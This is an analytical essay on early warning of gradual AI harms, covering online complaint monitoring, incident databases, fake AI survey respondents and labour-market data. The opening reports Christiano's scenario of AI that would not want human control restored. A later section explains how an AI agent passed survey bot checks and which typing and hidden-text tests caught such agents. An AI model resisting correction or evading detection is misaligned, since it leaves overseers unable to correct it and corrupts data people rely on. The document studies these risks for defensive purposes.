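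Forethought lists this gradual loss of critical reasoning among its lesser worries, as something that makes other risks worse. Christiano gives it a larger role. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he accepts that AI might scheme against people, but says the most likely danger looks more like a world in which very few humans understand the most important fields. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he says this could lead to people having created a collective system much more powerful than themselves, with no alternative to it. Eventually they would be unable to undo the change, because AI would be doing almost everything and would not want it undone. If he is right, the response window would have closed by then, however good the monitoring was.

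How fast people lose skills when they use AI is partly an empirical question, and it matters for policy because the four kinds of dependence call for different precautions. A government can reduce its dependence on a single supplier this year by buying from two, but to keep human investigators it has to go on hiring and training them, and giving them real cases, long after the software has become cheaper and usually better.

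### Experts, distrust and protest

People already rely on experts they can't check. Few patients can judge a diagnosis, and few members of parliament can judge an economic model. Christiano himself grants that, in the early stages, losing control to AI would look much like corporate lobbying or any other case of an agent putting its own interests ahead of its employer's. These precedents are a good answer to the fear of relying on AI in general, but they are less reassuring when thousands of offices consult one model. Doctors went to different medical schools, and a patient who doubts one can ask another, whereas a model that is wrong gives much the same wrong answer everywhere. Professions have shared errors too, sometimes for generations, so the difference is one of degree. Professions have also always trained their successors, and an office that replaces its junior staff with software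 may stop doing so.

People can also discount sources they distrust. Readers allow for the slant of a party newspaper, and a sensible minister would do the same with a company's report on its own products, but it helps to know which way the slant runs. With epistemic misalignment, people don't know there is a slant, so their only defence is to discount everything the tool produces. That would protect the minister from bad advice but would also mean ignoring the tool's early warnings. Society would then detect harms about as slowly as it did before, which would be disappointing but much less bad than the outcome Christiano fears.

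Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano's essay, was more optimistic. He argued that if people have AI that behaves fairly well, they will immediately use it to build better-behaved AI and to reverse things like the manipulation caused by maximising clicks on Facebook. If they have lost the power to reverse things, he argued, they will soon lose nearly all control. He therefore expected one extreme or the other, with little time spent in the slow decline Christiano describes. Christiano agreed that the slow phase might look brief to an outsider. His essay describes what failure would look like, but he said that in his median outcome people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

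Shulman's reply works better against Christiano than against Kulveit and colleagues. Christiano assumes that AI ends up pursuing the wrong goals, so better-behaved AI would remove the problem. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked, because the owners compete with one another. A firm with a perfectly obedient AI, for example, would still use it to replace the trainees.

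In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the decline. He says both papers treat people as onlookers, though new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals whose jobs are now at risk may be better placed to organise than the weavers were.

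He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, China's ruling party controls its economy tightly, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. If he is right, the harm would arrive at different times in different places. That could shorten the attribution lag, because researchers could compare young people's employment where firms adopted AI early and where they adopted it late.

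Jedlička is right that the gradual scenarios underspecify how people would respond, though Kulveit and colleagues do mention strikes, unions and protests, mostly to explain why AI would weaken them. Unions lose leverage when employers can turn to software, and a government with AI surveillance might stop a revolt before it began. Kulveit and colleagues don't say when resistance would succeed, which is a serious gap because protest is a form of correction that needs no AI monitor. Jedlička doesn't fill this gap either, and he acknowledges that he offers no complete predictive model and that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He adds that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

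Protesters can also aim at the wrong target. Jedlička notes that whether AI really caused a round of lay-offs matters less for mobilising people than whom the public blames for it. Angry voters might therefore shorten the decision lag by skipping the question of cause, but get a remedy for the wrong problem. Christiano similarly predicted populist pushes for reform that would mostly be badly directed. Societies have often recovered from the harm done by new technologies, but Jedlička thinks it would be survivorship bias to assume that they will recover from AI, which could disrupt the means of recovery in ways that looms and threshing machines never did.

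## Finding new harms in online posts, searches and incident reports

People often complain online about a harm long before it appears in official statistics. Rowe and colleagues looked for such complaints on Reddit, a website with more than 100,000 active communities, each devoted to a subject such as scams, chatbots or legal advice. They describe their method in enough detail to show where such a system could succeed or fail.

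### Sorting 5.7 million posts

To choose which communities to read, they labelled 124 posts by hand and used them to write an instruction that asked a language model whether a post described harm from AI. They ran this instruction on a sample of posts from all active communities in May and June 2026, and kept the 1,000 communities with the highest share of such posts. After improving the instruction on another 310 hand-labelled posts, they applied it to 5.7 million posts from those communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model kept about 575,000, or one in ten.

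The model then summarised each post in two or three sentences and reduced the summaries to 1.6 million short phrases, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement". It merged phrases that meant the same thing until 43,000 remained. Rowe and colleagues gave it the 20,000 most common phrases and asked it to arrange them in two levels, without showing it any existing list of AI harms. It produced 12 categories, such as privacy violations and psychological distress, with 47 subcategories. Finally, it assigned each post to every subcategory that fitted.

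About 45% of the posts fall under user frustration, often along with another category, and many of these are routine complaints about a product. Roughly 24,000 posts concern lost jobs and livelihoods, 19,000 concern addiction to AI or over-reliance on it, and 5,400 concern software that screens job applicants.

The step that keeps only the most common phrases is the worst one for early warning. A new harm starts out rare, so a phrase that only a few people have used could be the most valuable in the collection, yet it is among the first the system discards. Running the system more often would not help unless someone also looked through the discarded phrases.

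### How much the filter missed

To check the filter, two researchers read 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. The reported scores imply that 35 of the kept posts and one of the rejected posts really described harm from AI. That gives a precision of 0.70 and, within the sample, a recall of 0.97 (35 of 36).

That recall is probably too high, because the sample contained equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, while the full collection contained nine rejected posts for every kept one. If one in 50 of the 5.2 million rejected posts described harm, the filter missed about 100,000 such posts and its recall was nearer 0.8. One error in 50 is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The rate could plausibly be as high as one in ten, in which case the filter missed more posts describing harm than it found.

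Systematically missing one kind of post is a greater danger than losing a fifth of the posts at random, which would not hide a harm that thousands of people describe. Rowe and colleagues instructed the filter to exclude posts that don't explicitly mention an AI tool, a sensible way to keep out general complaints. But a graduate who doesn't know that software rejected her applications may describe her failed job search at length and never mention AI, so the filter would exclude her post.

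The researchers also acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, more male, more American and better educated than the public, and that they did not test the model systematically in other languages. Nearly all of them work for Google, and they used a Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to sort complaints that could include some about Google's products. But they have published their instructions so that others can repeat the work.

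### Harms that nobody posts about

Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the AI Risk Repository, a list of 24 types of risk that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere compiled from existing expert work. The categories from the posts fully covered 13 of the 24 types, partly covered 8 and missed 3. The three they missed were the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems themselves. Some posts discussed these subjects, but too few for the model to create a category.

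The Reddit categories fully covered rising inequality, worsening employment and over-reliance on AI. They only partly covered the loss of human agency and failures of governance, the types of harm closest to gradual disempowerment. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, and people rarely experience a loss of collective influence as something that happened to them. If a ministry starts following an AI system's advice nine times in ten, for example, a citizen has no personal incident to report.

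Reddit users also described harms that the MIT list lacked, including grief when a company withdraws a chatbot that someone has treated as a companion, and pay algorithms that leave delivery drivers unable to predict what they will earn. But the comparison only tests whether the list has a category for a harm. It can't show whether the posts would have revealed a harm before experts knew about it, since the list already covered most of what the posts contained.

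### From months to days

Rowe and colleagues argue that their system cuts the time it takes to detect a harm from months to days, but they don't measure this. Their best example is users' grief over losing a chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, and posts from grieving users jumped within days. They jumped again in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good.

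OpenAI didn't need a language model to notice this, because users protested so loudly in August that the company briefly brought the older model back. Rowe and colleagues also ran their analysis in 2026 on posts going back to January 2025, and it is easier to pick out an important rise when you already know what followed.

To test the system fairly, researchers would first decide how large a rise counts as an alarm. They would then replay the 18 months, giving the system only the posts available at the end of each month. They would compare the date of each alarm with the first newspaper article or official warning about the same harm, and count the false alarms. Rowe and colleagues plan to publish their dataset, so outsiders could attempt this. They leave for future work whether people's anxieties reliably come before actual harm.

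Complaints about AI at work would suit the test better than chatbot grief, because they grew slowly and no single announcement set them off. The share of posts about exaggerated claims for AI rose steadily over the 18 months. Many of these posts came from employees whose managers had ordered them to use AI and left them to correct its mistakes. The posts may have revealed the problem before any official measure did. But some of the growth may come from how the team chose its communities. It picked those that were discussing AI harms in May and June 2026, which would leave out a community that had complained a lot in early 2025 and then lost interest.

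### Counting incidents

Rowe and colleagues consider their system faster than two public databases of AI incidents, because both databases rely on formal documents or media reports. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, holds more than 1,600 reports that people have submitted. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to find incidents in the international news, and has catalogued more than 17,000. News articles are the main source for both.

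The AI Incident Database and the OECD also define an incident differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes both definitions. The AI Incident Database covers an "event" in which an AI system is implicated and someone alleges harm or near harm. The OECD definition also includes a series of events and harms to which AI led indirectly, and the OECD keeps a separate record of hazards that could plausibly become incidents. Its wording could cover slow harm, since a thousand firms each hiring fewer graduates is a series of events. But a journalist has to write about the harm first, and is unlikely to report that one accounting firm advertised three graduate jobs instead of five.

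The number of incidents is hard to interpret even when the databases cover a harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) says that without mandatory reporting, the count depends on how often harm happens for a given amount of use, how much people use the technology, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. Suppose reports of hiring software unfairly rejecting people rise from 100 to 200 in a year. If three times as many firms now use the software, the number of reports per firm has fallen by a third. If a newspaper has run a series on the subject, reports may have risen only because more applicants know what happened to them.

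*A pragmatic classification framework* argues that people report so few AI harms that even a database which wrongly counts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound. A lower bound is good evidence that a harm exists but poor evidence that it is growing, because the count also rises when reporting improves. This matters because growth is often the only sign of a slow harm. Public health agencies have the same problem with new diseases, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* adopts their practice of dividing an outbreak into phases. Each phase has its own possible responses, from watching for early warnings to requiring reports and audits. Agreeing on the phases in advance could shorten the decision lag, if people can tell which phase a harm has reached.

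### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was an early warning system whose lead time anyone could check. It estimated how much flu there was in the United States from Google searches. Google's engineers had compared 50 million common searches with past flu figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept the 45 that followed the figures most closely. Google's estimates were about a day old, while the CDC needed one to two weeks to collect reports from doctors.

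Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in the spring of 2009, which came outside the usual season. After Google revised the system, it began to overestimate flu. At the peak of the 2012–13 winter, it estimated about twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC recorded. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reported that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC figures would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

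Lazer and colleagues offered two main explanations. The engineers had 50 million searches to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, so some searches were bound to fit by chance. They had already removed searches about high-school basketball, which peak in winter as flu does. Google also kept changing its search engine. For example, it began to suggest related searches, which may have led healthy people to look up flu remedies.

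A language model that reads a whole post is much less likely to mistake basketball for illness, so coincidence should be less of a problem for Rowe and colleagues than it was for Google, but changes over time are as much of a problem as ever. Reddit can change its rules, a new version of the model may sort the same post differently, and a news story can teach thousands of people a name for something they had never complained about before.

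Because the CDC kept counting patients, people discovered that Flu Trends was overestimating flu. If the government had closed the CDC's slower system to save money when Flu Trends arrived, the overestimates could have continued for years. Lazer and colleagues still found the searches useful, since adding Google's estimates to the CDC's older figures gave better results than either source alone. Apart from lost jobs, few slow harms from AI have a count like the CDC's.

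### Nine real alarms and fifty false ones

Even a system that is right most of the time can produce mostly false alarms, if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a monitoring system finds 1,000 possible new harms in a year, and only 10 of them are real. It raises the alarm for 90% of the real ones and, by mistake, for 5% of the rest:

real alarms = 90% × 10 = 9

false alarms = 5% × 990 ≈ 50

The system has classified about 95% of the candidates correctly, yet only about 15% of its alarms, or nine of the year's 59, point to real harms. If each alarm takes a researcher a week to investigate, one researcher would need more than a year to investigate them all. That might be worthwhile if one of the nine turned out to be a large and growing harm. But an official who finds nothing in ten reports in a row may stop reading them.

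A stricter system might raise false alarms for only 1% of the harmless candidates, or about 10 of them. But if being stricter meant that it caught only 60% of the real harms, it would miss four, and a slow harm that it misses this year can keep growing until next year. It might be better to keep the lenient system and apply a second test to its 59 alarms. If that test were as accurate as the first, about eight real harms and two or three false alarms would remain.

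However, a second language model reading the same posts may well make the same mistakes about the misleading ones, whereas phoning 20 of the people who complained would provide new information. Rowe and colleagues similarly describe their own system as a way to scout for problems, and want interviews and community audits to establish what is really happening.

Their filter's precision of 70% is higher than the 15% in the example because its task was easier. About one post in ten passed the filter, and it is simpler to judge whether somebody is complaining about AI than whether a cluster of complaints is the start of a new harm. They don't report how often a growing category turned out to be a new harm.

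### Answers from people who don't exist

All these methods assume that a person wrote the complaint. Westwood (2025) tested a similar assumption about surveys in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, by building a program that fills in online surveys while posing as a person. One part of the program reads the page and enters the answers, with realistic pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which receives an invented identity (including age, income, education and home state) and remembers its earlier answers so that they stay consistent.

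Surveys usually contain trick questions to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood gave the program 20 of these, 300 times each, and it passed 99.8% of the time. He also set tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The program declined 97.7% of the time, as a person would. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the program always typed 17.

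Westwood then calculated how many fake responses it would take to change which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents each, and between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough. Each fake response would cost about five cents to produce, while a typical survey pays around $1.50, so ordinary fraudsters have a motive even if foreign governments don't.

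Another of his findings matters more for detecting harm. In a replication of an experiment on attitudes to war, the program correctly guessed what the researchers expected to find about 85% of the time, and its answers then leaned towards that result. If this happened in a survey on whether AI was making work worse, the fake respondents could confirm the researchers' suspicions and make the harm look larger than it was.

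Westwood showed that such fraud is possible but didn't measure how common it is, and a fraudster would still have to open accounts and get survey companies to select them. To estimate the scale, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on a range of AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched fill in the survey. They kept the five tests that many agents failed but almost no human did. The best one examined typing rhythm, and two others hid instructions in transparent text that a person would not see. Of the people they had watched, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On the seven online platforms they tried, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6% at Prolific, about as low as for verified humans, to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

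The suspicious answers also distorted the results of a question about AI. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Once the researchers removed the suspicious answers, the average on Mechanical Turk no longer differed significantly from that of the people they had watched. Some of the removed answers may have come from real people who pasted in text, so the figures are not an exact count of machines.

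Other researchers think the alarm is excessive. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found signs of AI in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 survey companies, and in around 16% of 400 answers from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and that outsiders can't test the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others exaggerate the threat by treating separate risks as one, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Mechanical Turk did far worse than the rest in both sets of measurements, so the choice of platform matters. On the better platforms, contamination looks like a minor problem that researchers can control, at least for now.

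These tests also weaken Westwood's claim that current defences are obsolete. He was right about trick questions, but Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every autonomous agent that ran on an enhanced version of his instructions, mostly because of how it typed. The only agent that escaped entirely came from an expert who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. Each run cost $6.23, while the survey paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not reassured by this, because the cost of running AI has been falling quickly. They add that fraudsters can learn what to avoid from every published test.

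Reddit posts are probably easier to fake than survey answers, because anyone can post and a monitor that reads only the finished text can't check how somebody typed it. Rowe and colleagues mention that social media contain more and more AI-generated text, and about 12,600 posts in their own data complain about it, but they describe no step for removing it. Their data include only about 300 posts a month about hiring software, so a campaigner, or a company that wanted to embarrass a rival, could raise the total by a third with 100 fake posts. If these cost no more than Westwood's survey answers, they would cost at most $5 a month. People could fake comments to regulators in the same way.

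Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest checking whole collections of answers for a loss of variety. Thousands of AI agents may be near-copies of one model, so their answers tend to resemble one another even when each looks normal on its own. This check would suit surveys better than complaints, because real people's posts also look alike when a company withdraws a popular chatbot and thousands complain about it in the same week.

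Westwood mostly recommends better recruitment. He wants survey companies to disclose how they verify identities, how many surveys one person may take and whether they check locations. For important research, he suggests going back to methods that are hard to cheat, such as recruiting people by postal address, interviewing them face to face or using administrative records. He warns against using ever harder puzzles, which would also keep out people with less education or weaker English. All these remedies give up some of the speed and low cost that made online data attractive for early warning.

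Identity checks may also deter people whom online research had been especially useful for reaching. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect undocumented workers, political minorities and others with a reason to avoid a register to be the most likely to refuse. Rowe and colleagues chose Reddit partly because anonymity encourages people to be frank. The largest subcategory under algorithmic bias in their data, with about 34,000 posts, concerns the software that sets pay and assigns work in the gig economy. A delivery driver who depends on that software for shifts may not complain about it under a verified name.

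## Tracking AI's effects on jobs

Employment is a good test of economic early warning because governments were counting jobs long before anyone worried about AI. Researchers can check claims that AI is causing job losses against monthly figures, while people who monitor online complaints rarely have an independent count to compare with their results. Even so, economists with hundreds of millions of records still disagree about what is happening to young workers.

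### How official figures are made

In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases its monthly jobs report on two surveys. In one, interviewers contact about 60,000 households and ask who is working, who is looking for work and what jobs they do. Fake respondents are much less of a danger in this survey than in cheap online ones. In the other, about 120,000 employers and public agencies report how many people are on their payrolls. The results usually come out about three weeks after the week they describe.

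Many employers reply late, so the BLS revises each payroll figure twice in the following months. Once a year it also corrects the total against unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly every job. In September 2025 it estimated that its count for that March was about 911,000 jobs too high. That was 0.6% of all jobs, but roughly half of the growth the BLS had reported for the preceding 12 months.

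For slow harms, lack of detail is a bigger problem than revisions. The employer survey doesn't record anyone's age or occupation. The household survey records both, but it includes few people in any one group. Suppose it includes 1,000 people aged 22–25, and in a normal month 20 of them start a job in an occupation exposed to AI. If hiring falls by a quarter, the number drops to 15, but even with no change in hiring, chance could produce anything from 11 to 29. Over a year, the same fall would reduce the total from 240 to 180, which would be hard to put down to chance. The survey can therefore reveal the change, but only long after it began.

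Unemployment figures can also miss the people most affected. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, point out in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) that many young people are looking for their first job, so they have no previous occupation for the survey to record. Others give up looking, and the BLS stops counting them as unemployed.

The Census Bureau's American Community Survey is far larger, but it is annual. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated their study of young workers in August 2026, they could compare their results with it only up to 2024. The Bureau had also changed how it estimated migration for 2024, and it advised people to compare percentages rather than totals where possible. That made it harder for economists to estimate how many jobs had been lost.

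### What payroll records add

Payroll companies hold records of people's age and pay and, in most cases, their job title. ADP, which supplied Brynjolfsson and colleagues with their data, handles payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. The researchers followed a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The 19% gap follows from those two numbers:

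actual employment ÷ employment if it had kept pace = 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

The study's headline figure has gone from 13% to 16% to 19%, but the three figures aren't directly comparable. The first two came from a statistical model that allowed for whatever else was happening at each firm, and the third is the simple comparison above. By the simple comparison, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points, not six. The researchers say that the simple figure requires no modelling choices, and acknowledge that their firm-by-firm estimates became more sensitive to such choices after they improved their data processing.

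Payroll records are useful mainly because they can be sorted by workers' age and their jobs' exposure to AI, not because they are fast. The first version of the study came out in August 2025 with data up to July, about as fast as the official jobs report. But hiring of young people into exposed jobs had been falling behind since 2022, and nobody had sorted ADP's data in a way that showed it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the main results every month on a public dashboard, so the next change should be easier to spot.

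ADP's records overrepresent large firms, manufacturing and people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only about 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The results are similar in professional, information and financial services, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points, but differ in education, health and public administration. Some of the difference comes from the Census Bureau's new migration estimates, which affect how the survey's respondents are weighted. Without the new weights, the survey's overall gap is 5 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the ADP data probably show the right direction of change, but warn against applying its size to the whole economy.

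Outsiders can download the results for each occupation, but not the payroll records. ADP gives money to the Stanford lab and may review the paper to keep confidential information out of it. ADP conceals the firms' names even from the researchers. They would most like to know which firms use AI, but without the names they don't.

### Remote work, education or AI

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that economists have blamed AI too soon. Since the pandemic many people have worked from home, which makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms may prefer to hire experienced workers. The occupations that are easiest to do from home are mostly the ones where AI is most useful. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, and the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77, where 1 would mean that they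 put occupations in the same order.

Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires, taken from people's résumés, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they analyzed AI and remote work separately, each seemed to explain a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025 in occupations with well above average exposure, compared with those well below it. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. They illustrate the effect of remote work by comparing financial analysts, many of whom can work from home, with carpenters. By 2025, about one in 20 new analyst hires had switched from junior to senior, relative to carpenters.

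Separating the effects of AI from those of remote work depends on occupations where AI exposure is high and remote work is rare, or the reverse. Lawyers and family therapists can often work from home but are relatively little exposed to AI, while bank tellers and receptionists are more exposed but can rarely work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations that people can't do from home, which remote work doesn't explain. They then applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the two studies' results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler classified people as junior by role and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age, so a 40-year-old who retrained as a programmer could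 be junior in one study but not the other.

Peter Cappelli, who studies management, told Fortune (2026) that *The Broken Ladder* measures remote work only very indirectly and AI use even less well. This is a little unfair on remote work, because one test found that firms and regions that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar firms and regions. The criticism of the AI measure is stronger, because an occupation's exposure shows what AI could do there, not whether anyone used it. Lambert and Schindler tried to allow for this by simulating errors in the measure, and concluded that the errors would have to be implausibly large to hide a real effect of AI. They also limit their claim to the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, whereas the gap in the payroll data kept widening in 2026.

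Education is harder to separate from AI than remote work is. In the firms whose payrolls the Stanford team could follow from 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 18 points behind the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. Schools and universities taught badly during the pandemic, so firms may have become less willing to hire recent graduates, in which case the smaller figure is the better estimate. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If that is why firms have stopped hiring graduates, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure, and the larger figure is better. More payroll data of the same kind would not settle which figure is right.

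The timing is just as ambiguous. The economist David Deming notes, in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the fall was only a return to normal. Relative to other occupations, exposed ones had gained about 13 points by mid-2020, when many people could keep working from home, and have since lost about 30. That loss erased the pandemic gain and left exposed occupations about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position. Most of the fall below that position came after interest rates had stopped rising. In a February 2026 follow-up, the Stanford team accepted that AI's effects might have started as late as 2024, according to Good Morning America. The title of Deming's article suggests that the two explanations may also be connected,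 since remote work may have split junior jobs into written tasks that firms could later give to AI.

Much of the public argument is about graduates in general, for whom the evidence against AI as the main cause is stronger. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers but that remote work helped to. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* rebuilt the New York Fed's figures from the public household survey and found that the narrowing gap between recent graduates and everyone else probably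 had less to do with graduates than with how many young people without degrees were in the labour force. These findings don't disprove the Stanford result, which concerns particular occupations, because a small fall in employment among young programmers and customer service staff would barely show in the figures for all graduates.

Researchers reported the signal a month after their data ended. Fifteen months later they still disagree about its cause, and earlier disputes suggest that this one may last a long time. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that studies of industrial robots still reach opposite conclusions about jobs, and that economists are still debating how many American jobs were lost to trade with China. The cause matters for policy. If it is remote work, employers could rearrange hybrid work around training and mentoring, and the University of Warwick's *New research shows that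 remote work, not AI* describes the problem as much more manageable. Lambert and Schindler think that more dramatic policies would be needed if AI were mainly responsible.

### The AI companies' own figures

AI companies can see something that no statistical office can, which is what people actually use AI to do. Massenkoff and McCrory use Anthropic's records to calculate what they call observed exposure. They start with a US government database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. From earlier research they take a judgement of whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task. They then check whether people are using Claude, Anthropic's model, for that task at work, and how. Roughly:

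observed exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × weight)

The weight is 1 if Claude does the task by itself, a half if it helps a person do it, and 0 if people hardly use it for the task. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 40% of her time entering invoices, which firms have handed over to Claude, 30% writing letters with its help, and 30% talking to clients. Her occupation's observed exposure would be 0.4 + 0.15, or 55%. In the real data, computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 75%, and nearly a third of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

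With this measure and the government's household survey, Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations. However, they could only have detected a difference of about one percentage point or more, so they would probably have missed a rise from 3% to 3.5%. They also found that young people were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. It agrees with the payroll data, and anyone can check it because the survey is public. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart of these hiring rates in March 2026 because the labels for exposed and unexposed workers were swapped.

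Nobody outside the company can check the other half of the work in the same way. Anthropic publishes totals from its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, but it can't publish the conversations without violating users' privacy. It doesn't have people read them either. For Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), Claude answered a standard set of questions about each conversation in a sample, such as whether it was for work and whether Claude had succeeded. If Claude tends to mistake students' homework for office work, or to overrate its own performance, outsiders can't show it without the transcripts. The index also reveals little about people who use a rival's product. If a bank switched its call centres from Claude to ChatGPT, customer service could appear to be using less AI when it was using just as much.

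The company has also changed how it collects the data. The figures it released in March 2025 covered only conversations in its own app, and later releases added requests from other companies' software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed both the early and later figures and found each time that young people's employment had fallen where Claude did tasks by itself. They call the pattern across age groups their most direct evidence of how AI affects jobs. That evidence depends partly on the company's AI having sorted its own conversations correctly.

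In this research, AI has mostly labelled the data, and economists have used ordinary statistics to detect the effects. The Stanford team ranked occupations using task scores from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and Claude judged whether people were handing work over or getting help with it. Lambert and Schindler measured remote work using job advertisements that a language model had read. Economists found the gap among young workers because they thought to look for it in payroll records. Relying on AI seems tolerable here, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other ways of ranking occupations, one of which dates from 2018, and found much the same decline each time.

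Studies that draw on the same usage data can still reach quite different conclusions. Edlich and Slok (2026), of the asset manager Apollo, combined Anthropic's data with wages and employment in 321 occupations up to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, while employment didn't change. The Stanford team found that employment fell among 22–25-year-olds, while base pay hardly changed. The employment results are easier to reconcile, because a fall in that age group barely shows up in a total for all ages, but the disagreement over pay is harder to explain. A union deciding whether to bargain over wages or recruitment would get no clear answer.

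### When the question changes

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau also surveys businesses on whether they use AI. When it began asking, in September 2023, 3.7% of firms said yes, according to Employ America, a research group. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and then it began to ask about AI in any business function. An accounting firm that used a chatbot only to write its job advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. After the change, the reported share of firms using AI rose from roughly one in ten to more than one in six.

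The graph shows AI use nearly doubling over the winter, but the wording of the survey question also changed. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which compares the spread of AI with that of earlier technologies, mentions the change in a note to its chart, but people often copy charts without their notes. The new question is probably better because it also covers uses of AI outside production, but researchers can't directly join its results to the old figures. Statisticians usually solve this by asking some firms the old question and others the new one for a few months, which shows how much of the jump comes from the wording.

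A break like this could set off a false alarm in an automated monitor that scanned thousands of series for sudden changes, because it would look just like the events the monitor was built to find. The break would matter even more if a legislature had tied benefits to the affected statistic.

### Asking employers why they cut jobs

If researchers can't establish from statistics why jobs disappear, governments could ask employers. American firms with at least 100 workers already have to give 60 days' notice of large lay-offs, but federal law doesn't make them say whether AI was the reason. In 2025 New York State added a box to its lay-off notice form for employers to tick if automation had contributed. Journalists reported later that year that no employer had ticked it. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large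 companies and federal agencies report AI-related lay-offs, and jobs left unfilled because of AI, to the Department of Labor every quarter.

Unfilled jobs are likely to matter more than lay-offs. *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, reports that Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American companies in 2026. Only two of the companies had laid somebody off because automation had eliminated their role, while two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Another nine had cut back on contractors, and one financial firm had let go of well over a hundred contractors abroad, who might not appear in American job figures. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, so they are not typical, but a register of lay-offs would have missed most of what they described.

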